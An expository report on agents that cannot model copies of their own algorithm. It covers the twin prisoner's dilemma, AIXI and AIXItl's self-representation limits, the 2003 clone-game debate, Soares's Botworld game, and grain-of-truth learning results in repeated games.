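# Agents that cannot model other copies of their own algorithm

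## What it means to play against a copy, and three ways to fail at it

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a game between two copies of one program. Each copy chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, simultaneously and without communicating. Both do well if both cooperate and badly if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other chooses. Because the two run the same program on the same information, they will make the same choice. An agent that could take this into account would have a reason to cooperate that it lacks against a stranger. Many agents cannot or do not take it into account, including some of the most powerful reasoners that theorists have defined on paper and some language models now in use.

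An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A program is an algorithm written so that a machine can run it, and two programs that look quite different can carry out the same algorithm. A strategy is a player's whole plan for a game. Here it is either "cooperate" or "defect", and in longer games it is a rule that gives a move for every history of play. A copy of an agent is another running instance of the same algorithm, with its own inputs and outputs. Copies need not care about each other. If the algorithm's goal is to collect points for whichever instance is running it, two copies are rivals, like two people who both want the last seat on a train.

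### The game and its one equilibrium

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda for getting AI agents to cooperate, uses the following payoffs. The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name, for an audience of psychologists. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the version with twins in 1969.

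Defecting earns 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns more in both cases, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player, so in this game defecting is the best response to any strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. Nor is it an equilibrium when only one player cooperates, because that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

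Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and some games have no equilibrium without one. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar from the second if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. For any definite pair of choices, the loser would have done better by switching, and the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, randomising does not make cooperation an equilibrium. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average, while defecting earns 4q + (1 − q), which is 3q + 1. Defecting earns one point more for every q, so any strategy that sometimes cooperates is never a best response, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed.

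If two copies both follow this argument, each defects and gets 1. If their shared algorithm cooperated instead, each would get 3. Two deterministic copies with the same inputs always make the same choice, so neither can get the 4 that made defection attractive. Always cooperating is still best if each copy randomizes independently. If the shared algorithm cooperates with probability p, each copy gets 3p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² on average, which simplifies to 1 + 2p and rises from 1 when both always defect to 3 when both always cooperate.

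The copies don't need to communicate for their choices to match. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put the twins in separate rooms, with $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation and $1,000 each for mutual defection. They compare such cases to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but someone who sees one give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other will show the same answer for that sum.

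The likeness does not have to be perfect either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an opponent who matches the agent's choice 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, an agent that treats its own choice as a sign of the other's expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 from defecting. The two expected payoffs are equal when the chance of a match is two thirds. This break-even point depends on the stakes. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) put it at 50.05% for stakes of a thousand dollars against a million.

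Lewis himself thought none of this was a reason to cooperate. He held that it is rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because a prisoner's choice now cannot affect what the other does, and defecting leaves him a thousand dollars better off either way. Philosophers still disagree about this. Mutual defection can therefore be called a failure only in the narrow sense that two copies of a defecting algorithm earn 1 each, while two copies of a cooperating one earn 3 each, which defenders of defection can accept. The difference matters most to whoever writes the algorithm, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concludes that a designer whose agent will face its own perfect copy should not build it to reason as Lewis did.

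### Why copies are ordinary for software

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that programs are routinely copied, and that different people may each run a copy of the same agent to act on their behalf. Training a language model produces one set of numbers, the model's weights, and an operator can run as many instances from them as the hardware allows. People, by contrast, almost never meet an exact duplicate of themselves, which is one reason the twin prisoner's dilemma long looked like a philosopher's curiosity.

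Some systems consist entirely of copies. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), a society of trading agents runs on one shared, frozen language model, and each agent is just a pair of prompts, a fixed bid and a stock of wealth. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists up to 300 sub-agents for Kimi K2.6, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, though sub-agents need not all run the same model. Copies deployed by different companies also meet. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues observe that agents in a strategic interaction often already share a model family, if not the exact system, partly because users pick from the same few most capable models.

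Exact copies are rarer than this suggests. Kundu and colleagues note that two language-model agents would need the same base model, quantization (the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory), surrounding software and prompt to be exactly alike. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) stresses that many real systems also combine a strong model with cheaper ones. Near-copies are probably the common case. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that agents may be similar because they descend from one base model or because they separately arrive at the same solution to the same task.

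### Three places where an agent can go wrong

An agent that scores 1 point against a copy of itself may have failed to represent the copy, to connect the copy's choice with its own, or to notice that it was facing a copy. This classification and the names below are specific to this report. The literature mostly treats the problems separately and under other labels.

The first failure is a missing hypothesis, which means that none of the possible worlds the agent considers contains an agent like itself. For example, a game-playing program might search four moves ahead and assume that its opponent searches at most three. When it plays its own copy, all of its hypotheses about the opponent are false, and Bayesian learning cannot add the true one because it only shifts probability among the hypotheses already there. Economists and computer scientists say that such a learner lacks a "grain of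 truth".

Lengthening the list is hard because an agent that is part of its world can't model that world in full detail without also modeling itself in full detail. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) put it in *Embedded Agency*, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Unlimited computing power does not remove the difficulty. AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment, is itself uncomputable, so it is not on its own list.

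Mutual prediction adds a further obstacle, which *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates with Matching Pennies. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. Even if both could somehow predict perfectly, no pair of definite choices would be consistent with their predictions. If the first player is going to show heads, the second, who wants the coins to differ, foresees this and shows tails. The first, who wants them to match, foresees that and shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it would show heads.

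An agent that assumes independence can represent its copy accurately, but it treats the copy's choice as fixed whatever it chooses itself. Suppose an agent has compared the two programs line by line and is certain that they match. It then goes through the payoff table one column at a time, finds defection a point better in each, and defects. The agent has all the relevant facts, so if it makes a mistake, the mistake is in the comparison, which gives weight to the two outcomes where the programs choose differently, even though the agent knows these cannot happen. Causal decision theory recommends this comparison, and evidential decision theory rejects it. Demski and Garrabrant pose the underlying puzzle with two robots that have the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though its decision controls both.

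In failed recognition, the agent can represent another agent as a copy of itself and would act on that fact, but it does not notice that the other agent is a copy. For example, two firms might license the same negotiating agent under different brand names, and the two instances might then meet by email. Each would cooperate if told that the other was a copy, but nobody tells them and nothing in the messages suggests it, so each treats the other as a stranger.

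Truthfully telling an agent that it is facing its own copy is a fair way to separate the three cases. An agent with a missing hypothesis has no way to represent what it has been told. One that assumes independence believes it and defects anyway, while one that had only failed to recognize its copy switches to cooperating. Kundu and colleagues ran something close to this test on nine language models. Eight of them defected essentially every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity, and six of the nine cooperated every time when it said they were 100% similar to the other player. GPT 5.4 mini still defected at 100% and tended to reason about the other player as a separate decision-maker, which looks like assumed independence. Because the prompt simply stated the similarity as a number, the result is evidence of how models use that information and leaves open whether they could recognize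 a real copy unaided.

### Curing one failure leaves the others

Fallenstein and colleagues used a reflective oracle to supply the missing hypothesis. The oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves query it, and it randomises when any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with access to the oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents of exactly their own kind.

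Such an agent's choice depends on how it evaluates its options. We can write the world as a program F that takes both players' outputs and returns the result. The first agent finds the value of an action a by computing F(a, A), where A is the other agent's output. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, A is the output of the same program that is doing the evaluation, but the calculation holds A fixed while changing a from "cooperate" to "defect". Defection comes out one point ahead, so the program outputs "defect" for both players.

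Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this design always play a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in the twin prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. So each agent still gets 1, even though its model of the world now fully includes the copy.

Learning over many rounds leads to a similar result. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives conditions under which players whose hypotheses cover one another's strategies come to play close to a Nash equilibrium. In an infinitely repeated game, that equilibrium can be cooperative. If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, neither gains by defecting first, provided both value the future enough. This cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation, so it works equally well between players that aren't copies of each other and is unavailable when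 the game is played once.

An agent can avoid both problems and still fail to recognize its copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a simple rule for programs that can read each other's code: cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect. Two programs with the same text cooperate and earn 3 each. Renaming a variable in one of them leaves the algorithm unchanged, but the texts no longer match, so both defect and earn 1. The rule allows for copies and acts on the likeness when it detects one, but its test for likeness is too narrow. A better test would help these two programs but not Lewis's prisoner, who defects even if he is quite certain that the other will decide as he does.

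## Why AIXI cannot represent another AIXI

AIXI is the best-studied agent whose hypotheses do not include copies of itself. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts out ignorant of its environment, learns from experience and collects as much reward as it can. Because of how AIXI is defined, if two AIXI agents meet, neither can describe the other correctly.

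### From programs to actions

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes back an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent reads both. Each machine also does its own calculations on a work tape that the other can neither read nor alter, so the two affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. AIXI is therefore a decoupled agent, meaning that it models its environment but does not model itself as part of it. Critics often call this arrangement Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

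An agent that knew the environment's program could work through every possible course of action and pick the best. AIXI doesn't know the program, so it considers all of them. The simplest version of its rule, from Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits on two lines if W stands for the combined weight of the programs:

```
W   =  Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))   over all programs q with  U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

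aₖ  =  argmax   Σ    …   max   Σ    (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W
         aₖ    oₖrₖ      aₘ   oₘrₘ
```

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the present cycle and m is the final one. U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Each program q is one hypothesis about the world. Given q and a list of actions, U returns the observations and rewards that would follow if q were the environment.

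A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million. The weight equals the probability of writing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in 1964 for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence x is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input consists of coin tosses.

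AIXI learns through the condition on q. By cycle k, the first k − 1 actions, observations and rewards are fixed, and the sum excludes any program that would have produced a different history. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

The rest of the second line is planning and is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible last action, AIXI averages the total reward over what might follow, weighted by W, and assumes it will take the best action when the time comes. It then does the same for the cycle before, and so on back to the action it has to choose now.

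Suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Going left gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and 0 otherwise. Going right gives a reward of 3 if the longer program is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the reward for going right were 5 instead of 3, its expected value would be 1.0 and AIXI would go right.

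Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Solomonoff's method converges to the correct predictions on data from any computable source. If a predictor that knew the source from the start would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a number on the order of the square root of E. Hutter could therefore present AIXI as assuming almost nothing about its environment except that some program generates it, an assumption that fails when the environment contains a second AIXI.

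### Why the other AIXI is not on the list

To act as AIXI does, a program would have to find W, which requires determining which programs reproduce the history so far. Some programs print the next symbol after a billion steps, and others run forever without printing it. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell the two apart, so a program trying to imitate AIXI would have no reliable way to determine when to stop waiting for the next symbol.

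Suppose the environment contains a second AIXI whose moves the first one can see. A correct hypothesis about this environment would have to output the second agent's move for every possible history. It would then be a program that computes AIXI, and no such program exists.

Leike and Hutter use a wider class of hypotheses than the formula above does, including random environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below. The second AIXI doesn't fit into this class either. If one of these environments gave AIXI's actual move a probability of 1, a program could compute AIXI by running the approximation until some move's probability passed one half.

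Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI is not limit computable. A function is limit computable if it has an "anytime" algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever someone stops it and eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. Some functions that no program can compute still meet this standard. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least meet it too, since otherwise the agent can't guide practical research.

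They trace the problem to two sources. One is that it is hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, even though either would do if they did. The other is a definition of value for endless lifetimes that counts only the futures in which the environment never stops producing observations. By changing the definition and requiring the agent only to come within a small margin of the best value, they obtain a limit-computable version.

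The strong result covers the agent with an endless, discounted future. For an agent with a fixed last cycle, like the one in the formula, they prove only that no program computes it, which is enough to exclude AIXI from its own list. Their hardness proofs are for a specific universal machine.

Enlarging the list of programs doesn't help, because the property that makes AIXI a strong predictor also keeps it off the list. The essay *Solomonoff Cartesianism* shows this with a simple construction. For any computable predictor, a second program can simulate it and always print the symbol to which it assigns the lowest probability. A third program can simulate the second and predict its output perfectly. Every computable predictor therefore does infinitely worse than some other computable predictor. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem because no program can simulate it, which is also why it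 isn't among the programs it considers.

Defenders of AIXI reply that it can still consider a computable approximation of itself. This is a good reply as far as prediction is concerned. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other agent has only two moves to choose from, and a rough model may predict nearly all of its choices. The other AIXI's full strategy is uncomputable, but the moves it actually makes may follow a simple pattern. If it always defects, for example, a very short program predicts it perfectly.

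Because AIXI cannot represent another AIXI, it loses its convergence guarantee, which requires the true environment to be among its hypotheses. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents typically work well only when this condition holds. A hypothesis that contains an approximate AIXI must include a schedule for how long the approximation runs before it answers. No schedule is long enough for every history, because such a schedule would make AIXI computable, which it is not. Adding special cases can improve the hypothesis, but every ten bits of corrections divide its weight by 1,024.

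Even if an AIXI had a good model of another AIXI, it would treat the model as describing something else in the world, not itself. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay written as a dialogue, argues that two physically identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other, and that neither could draw direct conclusions about itself from what its twin computes. People who see someone else take a drug can infer how it might affect them, because they think of themselves as one mind among many. An AIXI that watched an anvil crush its twin would learn what anvils do to such machines, but would not infer that an anvil could destroy it too.

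As a remedy, one reader of the dialogue proposed giving cameras and mirrors to several AIXItls, the computable version of AIXI, and letting each of them read the others' observations and rewards. After enough time, the shortest program that accounts for all this data might compute every machine in the room in the same way, including the one doing the learning. Another reader had already objected that a full model of an AIXItl doesn't fit among its own hypotheses. Neither side has a proof. Such an agent could plausibly learn a lot from mirrors about the box that its camera sits on, but the formula cannot represent the fact that this box chooses the actions. AIXI treats its own future actions as the best ones by definition, whatever any program predicts about the box.

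Later designs change the definition itself: reflective AIXI adds an oracle, and joint AIXI and Self-AIXI predict their own actions.

### AIXItl and its own time limit

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program is a complete decision procedure that outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates this reward. Then, in each cycle, it runs every program with such a proof and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

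AIXItl runs about 2^l programs of up to l bits, each for up to t steps, so Hutter puts its computation time on the order of t · 2^l. Any prediction AIXItl makes about an opponent has to come from one of these programs within t steps, but a copy of AIXItl takes about 2^l times that long to run.

| Length limit l | Time limit t | Steps one program may take | Steps a copy of AIXItl takes, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
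| 3 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,024,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 1,024,000 | 1,048,576,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,048,576,000 |

In the second row, a copy needs about a thousand times the allowance. The allowance in the third row is what that copy needed, but the larger allowance also slows the agent, so its new copy again needs about a thousand times the allowance. Raising l increases this ratio. With programs of 1,000 bits, *Solomonoff Cartesianism* puts the computation time at more than 10^300 steps.

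*Solomonoff Cartesianism* adds that AIXItl is longer than l and so also breaks the length limit. This is doubtful for large l, because the program for AIXItl consists of a fixed search procedure and the numbers t and l, and writing the number 1,000 takes only 10 bits. The copy is excluded because it exceeds the time limit.

An AIXItl can still run smaller versions of AIXItl. For example, one with a time limit of a million steps can run another with a length limit of 10 bits and a time limit of 976 steps, because 976 × 2^10 is just under a million. Whether such a small version is a useful guide to the large one depends on the game. Shortcuts also remain possible. AIXItl's own method takes time t · 2^l, but in a simple game a much quicker program may choose the same moves.

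### The clone game of 2003

Hutter called AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. In February 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, argued on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence that a human would beat AIXItl at a particular game.

Yudkowsky wanted the game to be physically realizable and intuitively fair, to have real-world analogues, and to measure success strictly by reward. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that the game would consist of mathematical statements like Gödel's, which are true but which a given formal system can't prove if it is consistent. Yudkowsky answered that this would not work, because AIXItl can do any reasoning about such statements that a human of bounded size can, and he expected it to be far better than humans at spotting them. He needed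 something that a bounded human can do and AIXItl can't, and he found it in games against a clone.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Take an uploaded human, meaning a person's mind running as a program, and choose t and l large enough for this program to fit within both limits.
2. Set up a prisoner's dilemma in which whoever enters plays against an exact copy of themselves. The procedure is the same for every entrant, and a computer can carry it out.
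3. The human understands that the other player is a clone, expects it to reason in the same way, and cooperates. So does the clone.
4. AIXItl plays against another AIXItl, which takes far more than t steps per move. None of the programs it runs can contain this opponent, so none can work out that the two will choose alike. It defects, and so does its copy.
5. The human therefore earns more reward than AIXItl, although the human respects the limits t and l.

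With the payoffs used earlier, a hundred rounds bring the human 300 points and AIXItl 100.

The third step requires only that some bounded human cooperates, which is hard to deny. A human who agreed with David Lewis that a clone's choice gives no reason to cooperate would defect and earn 1 point a round, like AIXItl.

The fourth step is more open to doubt, since repeated play might teach AIXItl to cooperate. Two deterministic copies that begin with the same history make the same first move. Each then sees the other make it, so their histories stay identical and they keep making the same moves forever. Each copy therefore sees an opponent that always matches its move in the same round. AIXI and AIXItl can both represent such an opponent, because the environment reads the agent's action before it writes the observation. The program only has to repeat the action, so it is very short. This hypothesis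 is wrong about how the opponent works, but all its predictions are correct.

The copies still have to find out that they mirror each other. If both defect from the start, what they see is consistent with either a mirror or an opponent that always defects. Suppose an agent considers only these two possibilities and gives the mirror a probability of 1%. If it cooperates once and the opponent always defects, it loses 1 point. If the opponent is a mirror, it gains 2 points in that round and in every later one. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile when at least 50 rounds remain. Both copies would try it in the same round and see it succeed.

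AIXI also considers infinitely many other possibilities, though, including worlds that punish a single act of cooperation forever, and their weights depend on the choice of the universal machine U. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score if agents are scored by their average success over all computable environments, weighted by a different universal machine from the one AIXI uses. So there is no general guarantee that AIXI would ever try cooperating.

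Learning doesn't help much if the game is played only once. AIXItl would have to give the mirror hypothesis more than a third of the total weight before seeing any moves, because only then does cooperating have the higher expected reward. A human does this by understanding the sentence "your opponent is your clone", with a lifetime of experience to draw on. If the copies receive different inputs, say from two cameras in different corners of a room, their moves may differ and the mirror hypothesis may fail. The claim that AIXItl can't cooperate with its copy is therefore too strong for a long game with identical inputs, but much more plausible for a single round or for copies that receive different inputs.

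Another reply is that AIXItl does earn less, but this does not refute Hutter. His theorems compare agents in the same environment, where what happens depends only on the actions taken so far. In the clone game, replacing the agent also replaces its opponent. The human plays against a human and AIXItl plays against an AIXItl, so their scores come from different environments. Against the human's clone, AIXItl could in principle do as well as the human, since one of the programs it runs does whatever the human would do.

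This defense of the theorems is correct, but it means that they don't cover any situation in which the agent's own program affects what it encounters, and a physical agent can't avoid such situations. The theorems also show less than they seem to. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every strategy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that ignores everything it observes.

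In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia extends the point about simulated humans by arguing that a large enough AIXItl contains a copy of the critic thinking about AIXItl, so AIXItl should be able to use whatever the critic knows. The critic answers that running a program is different from trusting it. AIXI trusts programs for being short and predicting its observations well, and gives no extra weight to a program that correctly models the agent's place in the world. For every such program, there are shorter ones that account equally well for the past and treat the agent as a detached observer.

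This answer works best for events the agent has never experienced, such as its own destruction. But in a repeated game, AIXItl observes the copy's moves, so a program that predicts them well gains weight.

### Putting AIXItl inside the game

In 2014 Nate Soares asked what happens when AIXItl is part of the world it acts in, and built a game to find out. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots move around and carry things. Each robot contains a small computer that stores its program, input, output and data in numbered memory slots called registers. Other robots can inspect these registers.

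The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. A second robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and shields that prevent robbery. At the end, the player scores the value of everything held by robots in the left cell.

Omega is willing to give up its cargo for the $1, but only to a robot that has visibly committed itself to the trade. Omega doesn't try to simulate the other robot, which might be running an enormous program. Instead, it reads the first eight registers and checks that they contain a specific, simple arrangement: a command to drop the cargo, a short program that will issue this command on the next turn, and loops that make the robot wait before and afterwards. The last loop may lead to any program, and the remaining registers can contain anything. This check never accepts a robot that would break its word,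 though it may reject some that would have kept it.

A winning robot moves right on the first step and has its registers in the required state when Omega inspects them. On the third step, both robots drop their cargo. The winning robot picks up the $100 on the fourth step and carries it home on the fifth. Soares wrote a small program with fixed instructions that does this every time.

He then considered a robot whose computer runs AIXItl, which observes through the input register and acts through the output register. The game restarts every five steps and the computer keeps its memory, so AIXItl has unlimited time to learn the rules, but it never gets the $100. AIXItl controls only the contents of the output register, while Omega inspects the registers that contain AIXItl's machinery. To pass the inspection, AIXItl would have to replace its own program for a few steps, and no output has that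 effect. More computing power would not help, and even the full AIXI would fail in a version of Botworld that could hold it. The best it can do is stay at home with its $1.

This game has no copies, and Omega is far simpler than AIXItl, which could easily predict it. The failure therefore does not come from having to fit a large opponent into a small hypothesis. As in the clone game, the reward depends on the agent's program as well as its actions, and AIXItl's model of the world leaves that program out.

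Critics answered that the fault lies in the device that turns the agent's output into the robot's movements. Every robot needs such a device, and a bad one can make any agent fail, however intelligent. If the device couldn't turn right, nobody would blame the agent for not turning right. One critic described a better device, which sends the state of the robot's computer to AIXItl as an observation, treats AIXItl's answer as a new program, runs that program to its end, and then restores AIXItl from a backup. A robot with this device could put its registers in order and collect the $100.

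Soares agreed that an AIXItl outside Botworld could write a winning program for the robot. But if its output overwrites its own code, the machine may no longer be AIXItl after the first step, in which case the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply. The backup avoids this by keeping AIXItl out of the way while another program acts. This restores the boundary that the game was meant to remove, and it works only as long as nothing in the world can reach the backup. Orseau and Ring (2012) had already complained in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* that none of the work on universal agents takes real-world constraints into account, above all limited computation. Soares named their model, in which the agent is part of its world, as a better place to study such questions.

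He also gave an example in which nobody reads any code. A robot and Omega each get 2 if they both cooperate, and each get 1 if Omega defects. The robot can instead exploit Omega, which gives the robot 3 and Omega nothing, but finding out how takes a long computation that gives off heat. A cautious Omega might therefore defect whenever it notices the robot warming up. Against such an Omega, a simple program that cooperates after little computation stays cool and gets 2. AIXItl runs its full search before every action, even harmless ones, so it always warms up and gets 1.

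One critic pointed out that a robot could get around this by always staying hot and nearly always cooperating. Its temperature then gives Omega no information, and Omega does better by cooperating as long as the robot cooperates more than half the time. This works against an Omega that adapts, but Soares had in mind one that openly sticks to its rule. Another critic remarked that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. That is a fair objection to treating the game as a test that humans pass and AIXItl fails, but Soares was asking only whether AIXItl is an ideal.

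The broadest objection is that all these games are hand-picked. A critic of Yudkowsky's argument wrote that for every game that rewards an agent for recognizing its copy, there are others where the ability is useless or even harmful. Soares conceded that one can always construct a scenario to punish a particular agent, but he argued that his game doesn't single out AIXItl, since Omega inspects any robot in the same way.

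The objection is stronger against the precommitment game, which requires one exact arrangement of eight registers, than against the clone game. The clone game is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest, which nobody designed with AIXI in mind. Its only unusual feature is the clone, and copies are ordinary for software.

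## Learners that must include each other among their hypotheses

AIXI is an extreme case of a difficulty that economists had already found in much simpler learners. A Bayesian player in a repeated game starts with a list of strategies that its opponent might be using. If the opponent is also a Bayesian player, its real strategy is a best response to its own list, so each player's list has to contain the best response to the other's. Two copies have the same list, so that list has to contain the best response to itself.

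### What a grain of truth provides

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever. They know their own payoffs, see every move and maximise their expected discounted payoff, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A player has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others really use. The paper shows that, with a grain of truth, Bayesian updating makes a player's predictions of the others' moves accurate in the long run.

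A learner that gives the opponent's true rule even a tiny prior probability will make only a limited number of bad predictions. Suppose the opponent follows a deterministic rule to which the learner gives a prior probability of 1/1,024. Whenever the learner gives the opponent's actual move a probability of one half or less, Bayes's rule at least doubles the probability of the correct rule, because the move was certain under that rule. The probability can't exceed 1, so this happens at most ten times, even if the game never ends.

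If all players predict the play correctly and respond to it as well as possible, none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer concluded that play must eventually approximate a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. For any margin ε, play comes to resemble an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or start with the same beliefs, and they may stay wrong forever about how the others would have responded to moves that nobody made.

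### A list that changes its own best response

A natural first list of hypotheses fails to include the learners themselves. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considers players who each believe that the other shows heads with the same probability in every round, but don't know that probability. In Matching Pennies, each player counts the other's moves. If the other has shown heads more often than tails, the player who wants to match shows heads for certain. But a player who chooses moves by counting isn't showing heads with a fixed probability, so both players' beliefs are false. Nachbar compares them to two players who are each certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

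Adding the counting strategy to both lists still leaves them incomplete. A player who thinks that its opponent may be counting can predict the opponent's moves from the count and plan its own accordingly. Neither list contains this strategy, and adding it changes the best response again.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which the process does stop. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and every strategy on the list cooperates at first but defects forever once the other player defects. One strategy never defects first. The others, one for each round t, defect from round t on even if the other player has not defected.

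For any probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, at least one strategy on the list is a best response. Once either player has defected, every listed opponent will defect forever, so the player should do the same. Until then, it learns only that the opponent hasn't defected yet, and it only has to decide when to defect first. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. A player who is sure the opponent will cooperate in this round, but expects it to defect in the next one with probability p, gains by waiting at least one more round if p is below about 63%. Two copies with the same prior therefore choose the same t, so they either cooperate forever or start defecting in the same round.

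The next example adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Suppose a player assigns an 80% probability to its opponent defecting from round 5 onwards and 20% to its opponent playing tit-for-tat. Both types cooperate for the first four rounds if the player does. The table gives the value of three ways to continue, counted from round 5.

| From round 5 | Against the defector | Against tit-for-tat | On average |
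|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the other defects | 9 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Defect forever | 10 | 13 | 10.6 |
| Defect once, and go back to cooperating if the other cooperated | 10 | 28.3 | 13.7 |

The last plan is the best, because defecting in round 5 lowers the player's payoff only slightly and reveals which opponent the player is facing. But a learner that follows this plan doesn't have its own strategy among its hypotheses, since the original strategies never return to cooperation after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first.

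If two copies of this learner meet, both defect in round 5. Each concludes that the other will defect forever, so both keep defecting, although each would have gone back to cooperating if the other had cooperated in that round. Their forecasts still come true, even though losing the grain of truth removes Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee.

### What Nachbar and Foster and Young ruled out

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that for many games no large list of strategies can contain its own best responses if it also meets certain standards of neutrality. Both players' lists must come from the same criteria, and the lists must not depend on the payoffs. Giving a player more moves must not shorten its list. If a strategy is on the list, trivial variants of it must be too, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. And for every strategy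 on the list that randomises, the list must also contain a deterministic one that always picks a move the random one might have made.

The theorem covers games in which neither player has a weakly dominant move, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs allow both of them to learn to predict every listed strategy and also to find a best response on the list. Nachbar proved that this also holds in Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors, however patient the players are.

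Matching Pennies shows why. If the player who wants to match uses a deterministic strategy, the opponent, who sees the same history, can follow that strategy with heads and tails swapped and win every round. If the first player could learn to predict this opponent, it would notice that it kept losing and that tossing a coin would do better. Its strategy can therefore be a best response only if it is convinced that the opponent will never play the swapped version. But neutrality puts the swapped version on the opponent's list. Nachbar later called this kind of swapped strategy an "evil twin" and extended the result to players who randomise and only approximately maximise their payoffs.

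The theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant in a single round, so the small closed list above doesn't contradict it. Nachbar argued that starting with a wide range of hypotheses doesn't explain how players reach equilibrium, because their beliefs must already be compatible before the first move. He didn't claim that learners must fail, since players who start in equilibrium both predict and optimise.

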